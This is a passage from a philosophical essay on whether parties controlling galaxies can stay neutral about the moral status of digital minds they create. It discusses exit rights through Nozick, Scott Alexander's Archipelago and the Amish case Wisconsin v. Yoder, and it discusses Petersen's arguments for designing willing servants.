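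Something similar would happen to created minds. If the parties set aside every disputed claim about a mind's status, they would still have to consider the maker's interest in doing as it liked, but would have nothing to weigh against it. A rule based on no position about whether the minds mattered would then permit the same things as a rule based on the view that they did not.

Defenders of abortion can also argue that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for months. She thought you would be allowed to disconnect him, even though he is certainly a person. If she is right, one can defend abortion while granting that the fetus is a person, though critics reply that she assumes a disputed view of what a mother owes. A party that runs minds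 on its computers cannot use this argument, because the minds do not use anyone's body. It also made them on purpose, and could have avoided any conflict with them by leaving the computers off.

### Borderlines of status

The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt thought abortion was one of a family of problems he called "borderlines of status". *A Comment on Religious Convictions and Lawmaking* (Garvey, 1986) summarises his view that theories of justice like Rawls's give rules for dealing with conflicts between persons, but not for deciding who is a person or what persons owe to everything else. Greenawalt thought that the kinds of reasoning everyone shares, such as logic, science and ordinary observation, could not settle these questions either.

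Greenawalt (1990), in *Religious Convictions and Political Choice*, gives the example of a bill to relieve the cramped conditions of animals on factory farms. Its supporters want calves, pigs and chickens to live better before they are slaughtered. Its opponents say factory farming provides cheap, tasty meat, and that farmers should be free to decide how to treat animals they own. No one in a rich country would starve if the bill passed, so opposing it makes sense only if human interests count for far more than animals' interests. So someone who says the law should leave farmers alone has already judged how much animals count.

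Greenawalt proposes that citizens may rely on their religious convictions when shared reasons don't settle a question, but should argue in public in nonreligious terms. This may be good advice for a voter, but it doesn't give the parties a common rule, because it lets each party consult its own doctrine about which minds matter, and those doctrines are what they disagree about.

He also wanted to exclude convictions that are contrary to reason, such as a belief that grey cats are sacred, held by someone who admits that nothing about them is scientifically special. Garvey objects that nobody can prove that grey cats are not sacred. He thinks the case is like that of people who want to save the snail darter, a small endangered fish, because they rely on a value judgement too. If Garvey is right, the parties would have no neutral reason to take digital minds seriously while ignoring a neighbour's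 claim that every spreadsheet has a soul.

Kramer suggests that people can stay neutral between all reasonable views if they first show that one of the views in dispute is false, and therefore unreasonable. Laborde doubts that this can be done often. Philosophers would have to show that people who believe in fetal personhood are as plainly mistaken as people in the eighteenth century who denied that slaves were persons. They have not come close to showing this, and digital minds are a much newer subject.

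The legal philosopher Michael Perry, whose work Hollenbach discusses, would give up on neutrality here. He agrees with Rawls that questions about what it means to be human are very important, and concludes that citizens should argue about them in public. The parties to a settlement could try this too. But unlike citizens, who have to go on living together whatever they decide, a party that expects to lose the argument can refuse to sign the settlement.

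### Disagreement about digital minds

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status and about which beings have it. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, describes several views. Many philosophers think that a being matters if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that consciousness of any kind is enough. On a third view, certain desires or a capacity for action can be enough, even in a being that feels nothing. It is doubtful that any existing AI system has moral status if consciousness is necessary, but some may well have moral status if a simple kind of desire is enough.

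Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to be conscious. Some think that a detailed computer simulation of a human brain would have the same experiences as the brain. Others think that consciousness may depend on the chemistry of living cells, or that a mind needs the right evolutionary history. Two parties could therefore study the same complete blueprint of a digital mind and agree about how every part worked, but still disagree about whether it was in agony or felt nothing.

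Surveys have found similar disagreement. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher put the chance at 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create such systems and what protection they should have.

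The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023, 3,500 people in all. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report the results in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). In 2023, one in five respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it. Both surveys predate the much more capable systems of 2026, so opinion may have changed. Support for a ban is also hard to interpret, because some respondents may have wanted to protect sentient machines and others to protect people.

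In 2022, Idaho passed a law against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes artificial intelligence, plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. Legal personhood is not the same as moral status. A company is a legal person although it feels nothing, and the law forbids people to torture dogs without making dogs legal persons. Idaho and Utah could still pass laws against cruelty to digital minds. But their legislators have decided part of the question of who counts by majority vote, and a party in the minority could fairly deny that the result was neutral.

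### Precaution and short lists

When people cannot agree about whether something counts morally, caution may seem best. A 1989 opinion article about abortion in the Los Angeles Times gives the example of a hunter who hears rustling in the bushes. It may be a deer, but if there is a real chance that it is a toddler, we expect the hunter not to shoot. Similarly, a party might be 90% sure that digital minds feel nothing and still think it reckless to take a 10% chance of tormenting a million of them.

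This argument has some force, but the hunter is in a much easier position. He already knows that toddlers matter and that he may shoot deer. He is unsure only which of them is in the bushes, and he could walk over and look. The parties may already know all the observable facts about a being and still disagree about whether it matters. They would also have to decide how likely it must be that the being matters, and whose estimate to use. If any party's sincere worry were enough, a party that believed spreadsheets had souls could stop all the others from using them. If the parties used the majority's estimate, the majority's theory of consciousness would in effect be law.

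Caution also burdens some parties more than others. If the settlement banned every mind that might suffer, people who wanted ordinary lives near home would give up very little, while total utilitarians, whose plans consist almost entirely of digital minds, would give up nearly everything. Both would give up much less under a rule against running minds in states that would be agony if the minds felt anything. They could accept this rule without agreeing on whether the minds felt anything, as long as each party thought there was some chance they did. A party that was certain the minds felt nothing would not have that reason, and could accept the rule only as a concession to its neighbours.

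A short list of clear wrongs might be easier to agree on than a theory of who counts. Before the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked a committee to consider whether a charter for all peoples was possible. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, one of its members, remarked that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The parties might likewise agree to ban torture without agreeing on why it is wrong.

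Parties that agree on a rule need to ask why they agree as soon as someone creates a new kind of being. Suppose one party opposes torture because pain is bad whoever feels it, another because human beings are made in the image of God, and a third because torture violates the rights of free and equal citizens. All three would gladly sign a ban on torturing humans. But if somebody then built a digital mind that feels pain but cannot reason or hold a belief, only the first party would be sure that the ban applies to it.

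The parties could try to avoid this by listing who can be a victim as well as what counts as a wrong. They might agree that the ban covers any mind copied from a human brain, and any system with internal states that work as pain does in animals. This would be a sensible compromise but not a neutral one, since a party that was sure no computer could feel anything would give up some freedom for a reason it thought was false. The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, whom Hollenbach compares with Rawls, thought the religious guarantees in the First Amendment were "articles of peace" and not articles of faith. A Catholic could support them as good law without accepting them as religious truth. A list of protected minds could also be an article of peace. Like any peace agreement, though, it would reflect what the parties needed from each other, and none of them would need anything from a mind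 that did not exist yet.

### Which lives are acceptable

Even if the parties agree that certain minds count, they still have to decide how a maker may treat them, and Laborde's work suggests that disputes about status will then reappear in another form. She argues that people who fully accept equality can still disagree about what marriage is. A conservative Catholic may say that gay people deserve equal respect, but that marriage is by nature a union for having children. To answer him, a liberal has to defend a different account of marriage, which equality alone does not supply.

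The relationship between a maker and a created mind is even less settled than marriage. The maker may see itself as a parent, an employer, an artist or a god, and these roles carry different powers. A parent may decide what a child learns. Unlike an employer, a parent may also set her bedtime but may not dismiss her for poor performance. Two parties who agree that a created mind deserves full respect could therefore still disagree about nearly everything that respect requires.

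They will also disagree about what makes a life good, and this matters more for designed minds than for human beings. The Global Priorities Institute notes that the main theories of wellbeing may give very similar verdicts on many of the kinds of lives people actually live. The theories disagree about strange imaginary cases, such as a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass. He is doing very well if wellbeing consists in pleasure and he enjoys the counting, but badly if it requires knowledge, friendship or achievement. Among humans, such cases are mainly of philosophical interest, but a party with the right tools could create a billion beings who live this way and enjoy it.

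Even parties that shared a theory might not be able to say where a life stops being worth living. Psychologists often ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. According to the Global Priorities Institute, there are reasons to think that the middle rung is well above the point at which people believe a life is no longer worth living. The institute also leaves open whether a typical American broiler chicken has a life worth living. A rule that every created mind must have a welfare of at least 20 would be hard to apply if nobody knew what kind of life counted as zero.

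All this helps a maker that wants its neighbours not to interfere, because they cannot give a neutral account of an acceptable life. But the maker doesn't have one either, so the neighbours' lack of one is not enough reason to leave the matter to the maker.

### Neutrality and the maker's own power

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* describes the idea behind Rawls's view as a requirement that the rules of a common life be justifiable to everyone over whom the rules claim authority. People usually have citizens in mind, but the rules in a party's galaxy also claim authority over the minds the party creates there, which are far more exposed to its power than its neighbours are.

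The political philosopher Matthew Clayton makes an argument of this kind about children in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not choose to live under their state, which can force them to obey and has a profound effect on their lives.
2. Because of this, a state should not govern them according to ideals of life that they could reasonably reject.
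3. Children do not choose their parents, who can also force them to obey and have a profound effect on their lives.
4. So parents should not govern their children according to such ideals either.

Clayton concludes that parents should not baptise their children or bring them up as either members of a religion or committed atheists. They may teach a child what different religions believe, and they should give her a sense of justice, which she will need whatever she comes to believe. His main objection to a religious upbringing is that it enrols the child in a way of life she is in no position to accept. He would object to a girl's baptism even if she kept all her options and left the church at eighteen. Feinberg's right to an open future reflects a different concern, that a religious upbringing closes off the child's options.

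The religious party asked its neighbours not to impose their ideals on it, and the minds it creates could ask the same of the party. They could make a stronger case, because the party could negotiate with its neighbours and refuse to sign, while the minds could do neither before they were made. The utilitarians would face the same complaint if they built minds that wanted only pleasure, as would the third party if it built people to prize their independence above everything else. On Clayton's argument, neutrality may forbid the plans for new minds that a party relies on it to protect.

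Many people think that Clayton asks too much of parents. A mother who prays before dinner and sings hymns in the car will pass on some of her religion unless she hides a large part of herself from her child. In *Family Values*, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2014) argue that parents must be free to share their enthusiasms with their children to some extent, because a close relationship depends on it, but they do not think that parents have a general right to shape their children's values. Their argument would do little to justify a party that built a billion worshippers, since it could hardly be close to each of them.

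A more serious reply is that neutrality makes no sense for a designed mind. Parents who decide against baptism leave their child with a temperament, some curiosity and probably other relatives to influence her, so she can still form her own views. But a mind built without any desires has no basis for choosing its own. Its engineer could assign desires at random, but the mind would be no freer to refuse them than if she had picked them herself. She could copy the average human temperament, but the utilitarians would object that this temperament causes most human misery.

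Clayton's defenders could answer that a choice is neutral if the reasons for it are neutral, even if its effects are not. Rawls thought citizens have reason to want some things, such as basic liberties and income, whatever else they want. An engineer could look for traits of the same kind. A mind will usually be better able to pursue its aims if it is free from constant pain, has a good memory, and can learn and change its mind. The engineer could choose these traits without favouring any particular way of life, but she would have no such reason to make a mind unable to doubt God.

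This answer works well for minds that might come to value many different things, but the engineer decides how many things a mind can come to value. If she builds a mind that will only ever want to praise God, it needs only enough memory for its hymns, and the ability to change its values would only endanger what it cares about. Saying that she should have built a more open mind implies that openness is better than devotion, which the religious party has denied from the start. The parties also can't settle the dispute by asking the mind what it thinks of its own design, because the engineer can build in its approval too.

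Clayton's argument also offers little protection to minds that could never hold a view about how to live. He objects to the girl's baptism because she will one day have convictions of her own, and her parents have acted as if she already shared theirs. A small euphoric mind will never have any convictions. If makers owed neutrality only to minds capable of convictions, a party could avoid that duty by making minds that are incapable of them. The neighbours might think it had chosen simple minds to escape its obligations, but to object on the minds' behalf they would have to say that it is better to be a creature that can ask how to live.

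## Giving created beings the right to leave

The parties might not need to agree on which lives are acceptable if the beings who lived them could judge for themselves and leave. An exit right is an enforceable claim to leave a community and live elsewhere. If every worshipper in the religious party's galaxy had this right, understood it and could use it immediately, the neighbours might still think the worshippers led narrow lives. But worshippers who knew what else was available and stayed would be more like adults who had joined a monastery than children born in one.

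A right to leave is a reply to the premise that created beings have not consented to their makers' rule. Nobody can consent to being created, but a being that stays when it could easily leave has in some sense agreed to live under its maker, and is then no longer a third party to the arrangement. Mill set a similar condition for the Mormons, whom he would leave alone only if they let dissatisfied people go. But a decision to stay would not excuse what happened before it, such as a miserable month that a mind spent before anyone told it that it could leave.

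### Nozick's possible worlds

Nozick built a thought experiment around this idea in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He wanted to know what a world would be like if it were the best imaginable for everyone living in it. You imagine any world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants you like, and it comes into existence. But every rational inhabitant then has the same power. Anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there, and its inhabitants can do the same in turn. (By "rational" Nozick means having whatever properties give human beings their full rights, and he does not say what those are.)

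Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants are allowed to leave for any other association they can imagine, and an "east-berlin" if some of them are not. An association is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would prefer and that they think would last.

Suppose Otto wants to be a king. He imagines a fertile valley with a palace for himself and four farmers to support him. Each farmer grows ten sacks of grain a year. Otto takes six sacks from each and gives nothing in return, leaving each farmer with four. But the farmers can imagine the same valley without Otto, where each of them would keep all ten. They leave, and Otto has no grain.

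Otto tries again with four new farmers, this time imagining himself as a doctor whose treatment is worth three sacks a year to each of them. If he charges each farmer four sacks, they are better off without him and leave. If he charges two, they stay. The most he can charge without giving them a reason to go is three sacks each, or twelve in all, which is what his presence is worth to them. Nozick thinks Otto need not settle for much less, because people in other worlds who wanted a doctor would bid for him. Nozick concludes that in a stable association people receive what they contribute, unless they have all accepted some other rule, such as equal shares.

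The same reasoning applies to several rulers. An association is unstable if everyone in some group of its inhabitants would do better in a world containing only that group, so three aristocrats who lived off the farmers would lose them just as Otto did.

Nozick used the model to defend a minimal state, which would protect people from force and let them form whatever communities they liked. It is also a model of makers and the beings they make, since Otto creates the farmers for his own purposes and then has to let them go. He may replace them, because the model lets anyone whose inhabitants have left imagine others. This does him little good in the model, as the new farmers leave too. But if leaving took a month, he could replace them every month and always have four farmers in his fields, even though none would serve him for long.

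### Making them want to stay

Otto could also keep his first kingdom by imagining different farmers. Nozick noticed that you might create people who want more than anything to live in the world you designed, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave, because no other world could seem better to them.

Nozick therefore bans imagining a world from whose description it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or most want to live with a certain kind of person and do whatever he says. Otto might try to get around the ban by giving the farmers a childhood that he knows will make them love kings, so Nozick also bans describing conditions that the imaginer knows will cause such wants. He allows conditions that cause them without the imaginer's knowledge, reasoning that nobody can exploit an effect he doesn't know about. If people find more loopholes,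 he would close them one at a time.

Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that without this ban, any world could be stable, so stability would be meaningless. Bader suggests the simpler rule of generating the inhabitants at random. Otto could then design the valley and its laws, but he would have to live with whoever was generated.

Even with the ban, a stable world can be unpleasant. Nozick lets the imaginer suppose that everyone in his world, including himself, accepts some general principle for dividing things up. Otto could create farmers who all believed that doctors deserve half of every harvest, provided he believed it too. Nozick concedes that such a principle "might be quite atrocious".

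The ban burdens no one in a thought experiment, but it would demand a lot of parties that could really build minds. The religious party knows that minds designed to love God will prefer a galaxy of worshippers. A strict version of Nozick's rule would forbid the party to build such minds, and the party would answer that every designer has to give a mind some desires. How much a maker may shape its creations' desires is a large question in itself, but without some limit, a right to leave would be useless to any being whose maker used Otto's trick.

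### Leaving a real community

Nozick lists several ways the actual world differs from his model. We cannot create all the people we would like to live with, though a party that could build digital minds would come close. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Communities also interfere with each other.

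These differences make it harder to learn anything from people staying. If a farmer would be happier across the sea but cannot afford the boat, he will remain in Otto's valley, and it will look as stable as a valley full of contented farmers. Bader argues that stability is a sign of a good community only when members could leave without losing anything and nobody has forced them to remain. Neither condition ever holds completely, so staying is weaker evidence of consent the harder it is to leave.

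Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave, and Nozick gives this job to a central authority. He admits that the rules would be complicated. A man might want to leave even though his community paid for his education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills at home. He might be abandoning his family or escaping punishment for a crime, and it is unclear what property he could take with him.

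A maker could use the first of these cases as a general excuse for not letting its creations leave. If a maker may charge its creations for the cost of making them, a robot that cost $1,000 to build begins life $1,000 in debt, and its maker can refuse to let it go until it pays. But the man in Nozick's example had agreed to the terms of his education, whereas a being can't agree to anything before it exists, so its maker has no such contract to enforce.

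The maker might instead ask its creations to sign away their right to leave after it has made them. Nozick believed that a free society would let an adult sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree. He added that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". If a whole generation signed its freedom away, its children would therefore still be free when they came of age. This principle prevents a maker from giving up its creations' right to leave on their behalf, but the maker could still ask each new mind to sign the right away in its first five minutes. The right would be of little use to created beings unless they were unable to sign it away, at least until they had some experience of the world.

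Nozick says children present "yet more difficult problems". He says somebody must ensure they know about the range of communities they could live in. But their own community may think it important that they not learn of a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He doesn't resolve this conflict, and gives it as an example of the work still to do.

### An archipelago with a government

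The blogger Scott Alexander tries to settle it in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals an uncharted chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start colonies that ban sexual deviancy, libertarians start colonies with no regulations on business, and people who want to lose weight start colonies where nobody may leave out open boxes of doughnuts. Each colony can choose its own form of government, including absolute monarchy.

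Kukathas's archipelago has no ruler, but Alexander's has a central government called UniGov, which prevents the colonies from invading or polluting each other. It also prevents what he calls memetic contamination, which means that nobody may expose a colony to more of the others' ideas than it wants. UniGov's most important task is to protect the interests of children.

In Alexander's example, a group of conservative Christians are very happy in their new colony, Christiantopia, until they have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask a UniGov embassy for a ticket out, and UniGov will fly her for free to a colony that suits her better. If anyone tries to stop her from reaching the embassy or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

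Alexander doesn't think the ticket is nearly enough. An abused child may be too young to know that she can escape, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on raising children. It also sends a representative to teach every child about the other colonies and give her directions to the nearest place where she can ask to leave. The representative lists the colonies, starting with UniGov's capital, which accepts anyone, and ending with a reminder that people with enough supporters can get a ship and found their own.

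By this point the colonies are doing more than leaving each other alone, since a common government taxes them, keeps embassies near them, regulates their families and teaches their children. The class conflicts with the rule about contamination, because a colony can shut out every foreign idea except those that UniGov's teacher brings. Alexander wants the class to give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but Christiantopia and UniGov may disagree about which of them is brainwashing the children. He imagines that everyone will be proud to belong to the Archipelago, but Christiantopia might be less proud if some of its daughters leave.

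Anyone who fears a powerful central court has reason to fear UniGov too. But a party that defends itself by saying its creations are free to leave cannot easily object to every arrangement that would make this true. It has to let someone else tell them about this freedom and check that they have it.

Alexander hopes that the threat of leaving will also help those who stay. If workers can leave for a better factory, their employer will have to treat them well enough to keep them. This works only while the employer needs them. Like Otto with his endless supply of farmers, a maker that could replace each mind that left with a new copy would be under much less pressure to treat its minds well.

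He also doubts that many people would go. Americans can buy a passport cheaply, and they can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws. Few of them move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends where they are. Alexander asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" This could mean that most people like where they live, but many people with serious complaints also stay, because leaving would mean losing everyone they know.

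### Amish children

Amish children show how hard it is to tell whether someone is free to leave. The Amish are Christians who mostly live in rural communities and avoid much modern technology. Wisconsin required parents to send their children to school until age sixteen. According to the Berkley Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, several Amish parents refused to send theirs to high school because they believed it would endanger their own salvation and their children's. The state convicted them, but in 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

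According to a summary on the website Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, the Chief Justice pointed out that most Amish children grew up to be self-sufficient and law-abiding, and that nothing in the record showed that their parents were endangering their health or safety. This is good evidence that an Amish upbringing prepares people for Amish life, but weaker evidence that it prepares them for any other kind of life.

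Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the ruling as it applied to Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but not as it applied to two other children, who had not. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, describes Douglas as a defender of children's neglected prerogatives and quotes his remark that "the children themselves have constitutionally protectible interests". Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents', but the record would be expected to lack such evidence if nobody had asked them.

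When Sarah Prince let her niece offer magazines in the street, the girl's apparent willingness made no difference to the Court. Frieda was older, and Douglas accepted her word. But she had grown up among the Amish, and saying she wanted to go to high school would have helped the state against her own father. A created being might find it just as hard to say it wanted to leave if its maker was listening.

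Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, mentions Justice Byron White's point that many of the children leave the faith when they grow up and then have to make their way in the wider world. The parents could say that this proves their children are free to leave. It also gives Wisconsin a reason to want them better prepared.

Feinberg's idea of a right to an open future helps explain that reason. *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats Yoder as a test case for this right. Feinberg thought that some of a child's rights belong to the adult she will become, and that others hold them in trust for her until then. People can violate such a right long before she can use it. Someone who cripples a baby takes away her freedom to walk, though she cannot walk yet. Parents who bring up a child so that she could never manage outside their community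 may likewise take away her freedom to leave it.

The Amish parents could reply that high school closes off possibilities too. A girl who spends her teens among classmates with cars and televisions may never be able to settle happily into Amish life. So there is no neutral way to give a child the most open future possible. But a right to leave requires only that the girl could find a tolerable life elsewhere if she wanted one, and an extra year or two of school would probably help with that.

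The Amish ask for consent by baptising people only when they are old enough to choose. In many communities, teenagers first go through *rumspringa*, a period when parents relax the rules and some teenagers try driving, drinking and going to parties. Most later join the church. The political scientist Steven Mazie has used the custom to examine what a meaningful right of exit would involve.

*Rumspringa* gives Amish teenagers more choice than many religious upbringings do. It also comes before baptism, so those who leave then usually avoid the shunning that many Amish communities impose on baptised members who leave. But a girl can spend it riding to parties in a friend's car and learn little about what working as a nurse would be like. She then has to choose between a life she knows well, among the people she loves, and one she has seen mostly at weekends.

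### What it costs to leave

Okin thought that any liberal defence of group rights must put the individual's right to leave the group they were born into above them. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, quotes her view that this right "trumps any group right". But Okin was concerned with *realistic* rights of exit, as the subtitle of her article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) indicates. A brother and sister may have the same legal right to leave their village. If he has a trade and some savings, while she left school at twelve and has two small children and no money of her own, only he can easily use it.

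Ben-Porath describes what happened to young men who left the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect in the United States. Some left voluntarily, and the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many of these "lost boys" later suffered from unemployment or drug problems. Their example may also have discouraged other boys from leaving, so a bare right to leave can make people less willing to use it.

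Stronger measures have their own drawbacks. After allegations of rape, child abuse and forced underage marriage, officials removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch in Texas. This gave them a chance to get away, but some of the women had said they didn't want to go. Reforms that would make leaving easier, such as changing how a community divides property or educates its children, can also change the way of life that most members want to keep.

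Ben-Porath would keep a narrow right of exit that protects basic human rights, and add what she calls entrance paths, policies that help people who have left their community find work, friends and a place in civic life, much as a country may help documented immigrants. These policies would change the larger society instead of the community, and would mainly help adults.

A right to leave is appealing in a settlement between galaxies because neighbours who dislike how a party treats its creations could offer those beings a better place to live without crossing the party's border. The offer would also test how much the neighbours cared, since they would have to provide the resources themselves. But it would help only those beings who could get there.

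Some of what people lose by leaving a community is not the community's fault. Ben-Porath cites Levy's observation that a culture people could leave without losing anything would hardly be a culture at all. Someone who leaves a choir will miss the singing, though the choir has done nothing wrong. But if the choir burned down her house for leaving, some of the remaining members might stay only out of fear. So it matters whether a maker has made leaving harder, and whether a being that left would have enough to live on.

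### What a digital mind would need

A digital mind depends on its maker much more completely than any Amish child depends on her parents. To be able to leave, it would need at least four things:

1. It must know what else is available, from someone its maker does not control.
2. It must have somewhere else to run.
3. It must have enough energy and other resources to keep running there.
4. Its maker must be unable to delete it or copy it.

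The first is difficult because a maker can control everything a mind sees. It could show the mind a false picture of the neighbouring galaxies, or stage a false departure in which the mind seemed to wake up in a new home but had never left its maker's computer. An outsider would therefore have to be able to check where the mind was running as well as talk to it.

Leaving would be harder between galaxies than between islands. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light years away. A mind could travel there as a signal at the speed of light, but if the nearest embassy were in Andromeda, a mind that asked it for a way out would wait about five million years for an answer. Each party would probably have to give up some of the computers in its own galaxy to minds that wanted to leave its rule. It would then lose complete control over its allotment, which is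 much of the reason to want one.

Resources matter more to a digital mind that leaves than to most refugees. A person can arrive in a new country with nothing and look for work, but a digital mind can't run without hardware and electricity. The parties could require makers to let each mind take the hardware it runs on, or an equal amount of other hardware. If the neighbours had to provide for these minds instead, a party might create billions of loyal minds and send them out to claim resources in other galaxies.

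Deletion is the most obvious threat to a right to leave, since few beings will ask to go if their maker can destroy them for asking. A maker could do almost as much by pausing a mind indefinitely. Copying is a less obvious threat. If a maker keeps a copy of each mind that leaves, another mind with the same memories and the same wish to leave remains behind. The copy should have a right to leave too, but the maker can copy it again before it goes, and so always have one left.

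A maker that could save and restore minds could also manufacture consent. Suppose a mind would ask to leave nine times out of ten. Each time it asked, the maker could restore it to an earlier state, with no memory of having asked, and let it decide again under slightly different conditions. The mind would have about a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to stay at least once in twenty-two attempts. The maker could then keep the version that agreed and truthfully tell the neighbours that it had chosen to stay.

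To rule all this out, someone would have to inspect the maker's computers continually, which is much more intrusive than UniGov's class. But a maker that accepted the inspections would have a strong answer to its critics. If a mind could really leave as soon as its life became painful, it would seldom suffer for long, and the neighbours would not need a theory of the good life to protect it.

### Beings that cannot leave

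Nozick gives the power to leave only to rational inhabitants. The animals in Otto's valley do not have it and could not use it if they did. Nor could a small euphoric mind that never makes a decision. Some minds might understand the choice but never have a real chance to make it, because they exist for only ten minutes or are in too much pain to think about anything else. A young mind might one day be able to choose, but only if its maker let it live that long.

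Someone else could decide for these beings. Parents take a baby out of a burning building without asking it, and UniGov could appoint a guardian with the power to remove a mind that could not ask to go. But the guardian would need some view of what was good for the mind to judge whether it would be better off elsewhere. The right to leave was attractive because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

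Almost any guardian would make the same decision for a mind in constant agony. A small euphoric mind that could not say whether it wanted to leave would be a much harder case. The third party might appoint a guardian who thought the mind deserved a richer life, while the utilitarians might appoint one who thought it already had the best life possible.

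## Beings designed to want the life they are given

Nozick would not let Otto create farmers who wanted above all to stay, but parties that could really design minds might find this easy and useful. They might use servile design, which means making a being whose strongest desire is to serve its maker's purposes.

Suppose a party's neighbours worry about its servants and send an inspector. She asks the servants whether they are suffering, whether they would like to leave and whether they agree to the work. They are cheerful, distressed by the idea of leaving, and sincerely say that they consent. Few human slaves would have answered this way. But the servants' maker chose the desires behind these answers, so the inspector may not have learned anything that the maker couldn't have told her.

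*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) discusses an example from Douglas Adams's comic science fiction. A cow walks up to Arthur in a restaurant and introduces itself as the dish of the day. It invites him to feel its rump and tells him how delicious it will be once it has killed itself. Arthur is mortified and orders a green salad, which offends the cow, whose whole aim in life is to be dinner that night. His friends point out that this cow consents to being eaten, unlike the cows he regularly eats, and they are right if consent settles the matter.

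### A robot that loves laundry

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making willing servants in several works. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) accepts that robots could be persons and that it is wrong to enslave any person. But he thinks slavery involves forcing someone to work against their will, and an engineer could instead build a robot that found the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm. Petersen sees no reason to turn such a robot away if it came to your house hoping to do the washing. A love of laundry may seem arbitrary, but so does the human love of tea.

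Petersen defends only designing beings from scratch. He thinks it is plainly wrong to take an existing person and give them servile desires they would have rejected. A robot that has loved laundry from its first moment has no earlier self who would have objected.

To show how hard it is to find anything wrong with this, Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person at the push of a button. Its buttons offer:

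1. A baby who combines your DNA with a willing partner's, and who grows in an artificial womb.
2. A similar person made of metal and plastic.
3. A person with improved desires, such as a passion for mathematics or no taste for tobacco.
4. A person who likes nothing more than making other people happy.
5. A person who wants to serve particular people, such as your children.

Few people could say what was wrong with the first button, and Petersen thinks each of the others is hard to distinguish from the one before. All of us begin life with desires we did not choose. Natural selection might one day produce people who were born loving mathematics or good deeds, and nobody would call them unfree. Petersen thinks it would be very odd if an exact duplicate of one of them, made by the machine, had less autonomy merely because someone had designed it.

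A follower of Kant might object that the laundry robot lacks autonomy. Petersen replies that if the robot can act autonomously, we respect its autonomy by letting it do the laundry it has chosen to do, and if it can't, then on Kant's view we can't wrong it any more than we can wrong a washing machine. Petersen expects that a being with a person's intelligence could reflect on its desires and even reject them, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. A robot that gave up laundry in this way would have to be free to leave, because forcing it to continue would be slavery.

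Petersen gives more weight to the objection that the robot's life is narrow. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Turning a Socrates into a contented fool would be wrong, but creating a new contented fool takes nothing from any Socrates. If adding a simple, happy life made the world worse, the birth of every dolphin would too. In a later chapter, *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) argues that even a robot designed to serve people sexually may be very well off.

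The argument from duplicates does not settle whether a designed being has a complaint against its designer. Two people may have identical scars, one from falling off a bicycle and the other from a stabbing. The scars are equally bad for both, but only the one who was stabbed can complain that somebody did this to him. Likewise, a woman born loving children and her designed duplicate may be equally happy and equally free to quit, and the duplicate could still have a complaint against whoever chose her desires. Petersen can answer that a scar is bad for the person who has it, whereas a love of children is not. His critics then have to explain what the duplicate's complaint would be.

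Petersen himself urges caution, because decent and intelligent people once thought they had good reasons to permit slavery, and anyone who would like a robot servant has a motive to believe arguments like his.

### Choosing someone else's purpose

The philosopher Mark Walker imagines a robot nanny called the Mary Poppins 3000, which is satisfied only when looking after one family's children. As soon as someone switches it on, it hurries to their house and begs to care for them. According to Chomanski, Walker thinks the robot's makers harm it by dictating its plan of life.

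*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) describes a stronger view held by Maciej Musiał, who thinks a maker impairs a being's autonomy merely by deliberately choosing its desires before it exists. This would apply to a mind designed to cure cancer as much as to one designed to fold shirts. A party would impair its digital minds' autonomy even by making them curious or giving them a dislike of cruelty.

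Bales doubts that being designed in itself impairs autonomy, because he would not think his own impaired if he learned that a god had designed him. Petersen similarly finds it odd to suppose that our moral standing depends on whether evolution or a god produced us. If they are right, servile design must be wrong because of something about the desires or the maker's reasons for choosing them, not merely because it is design.

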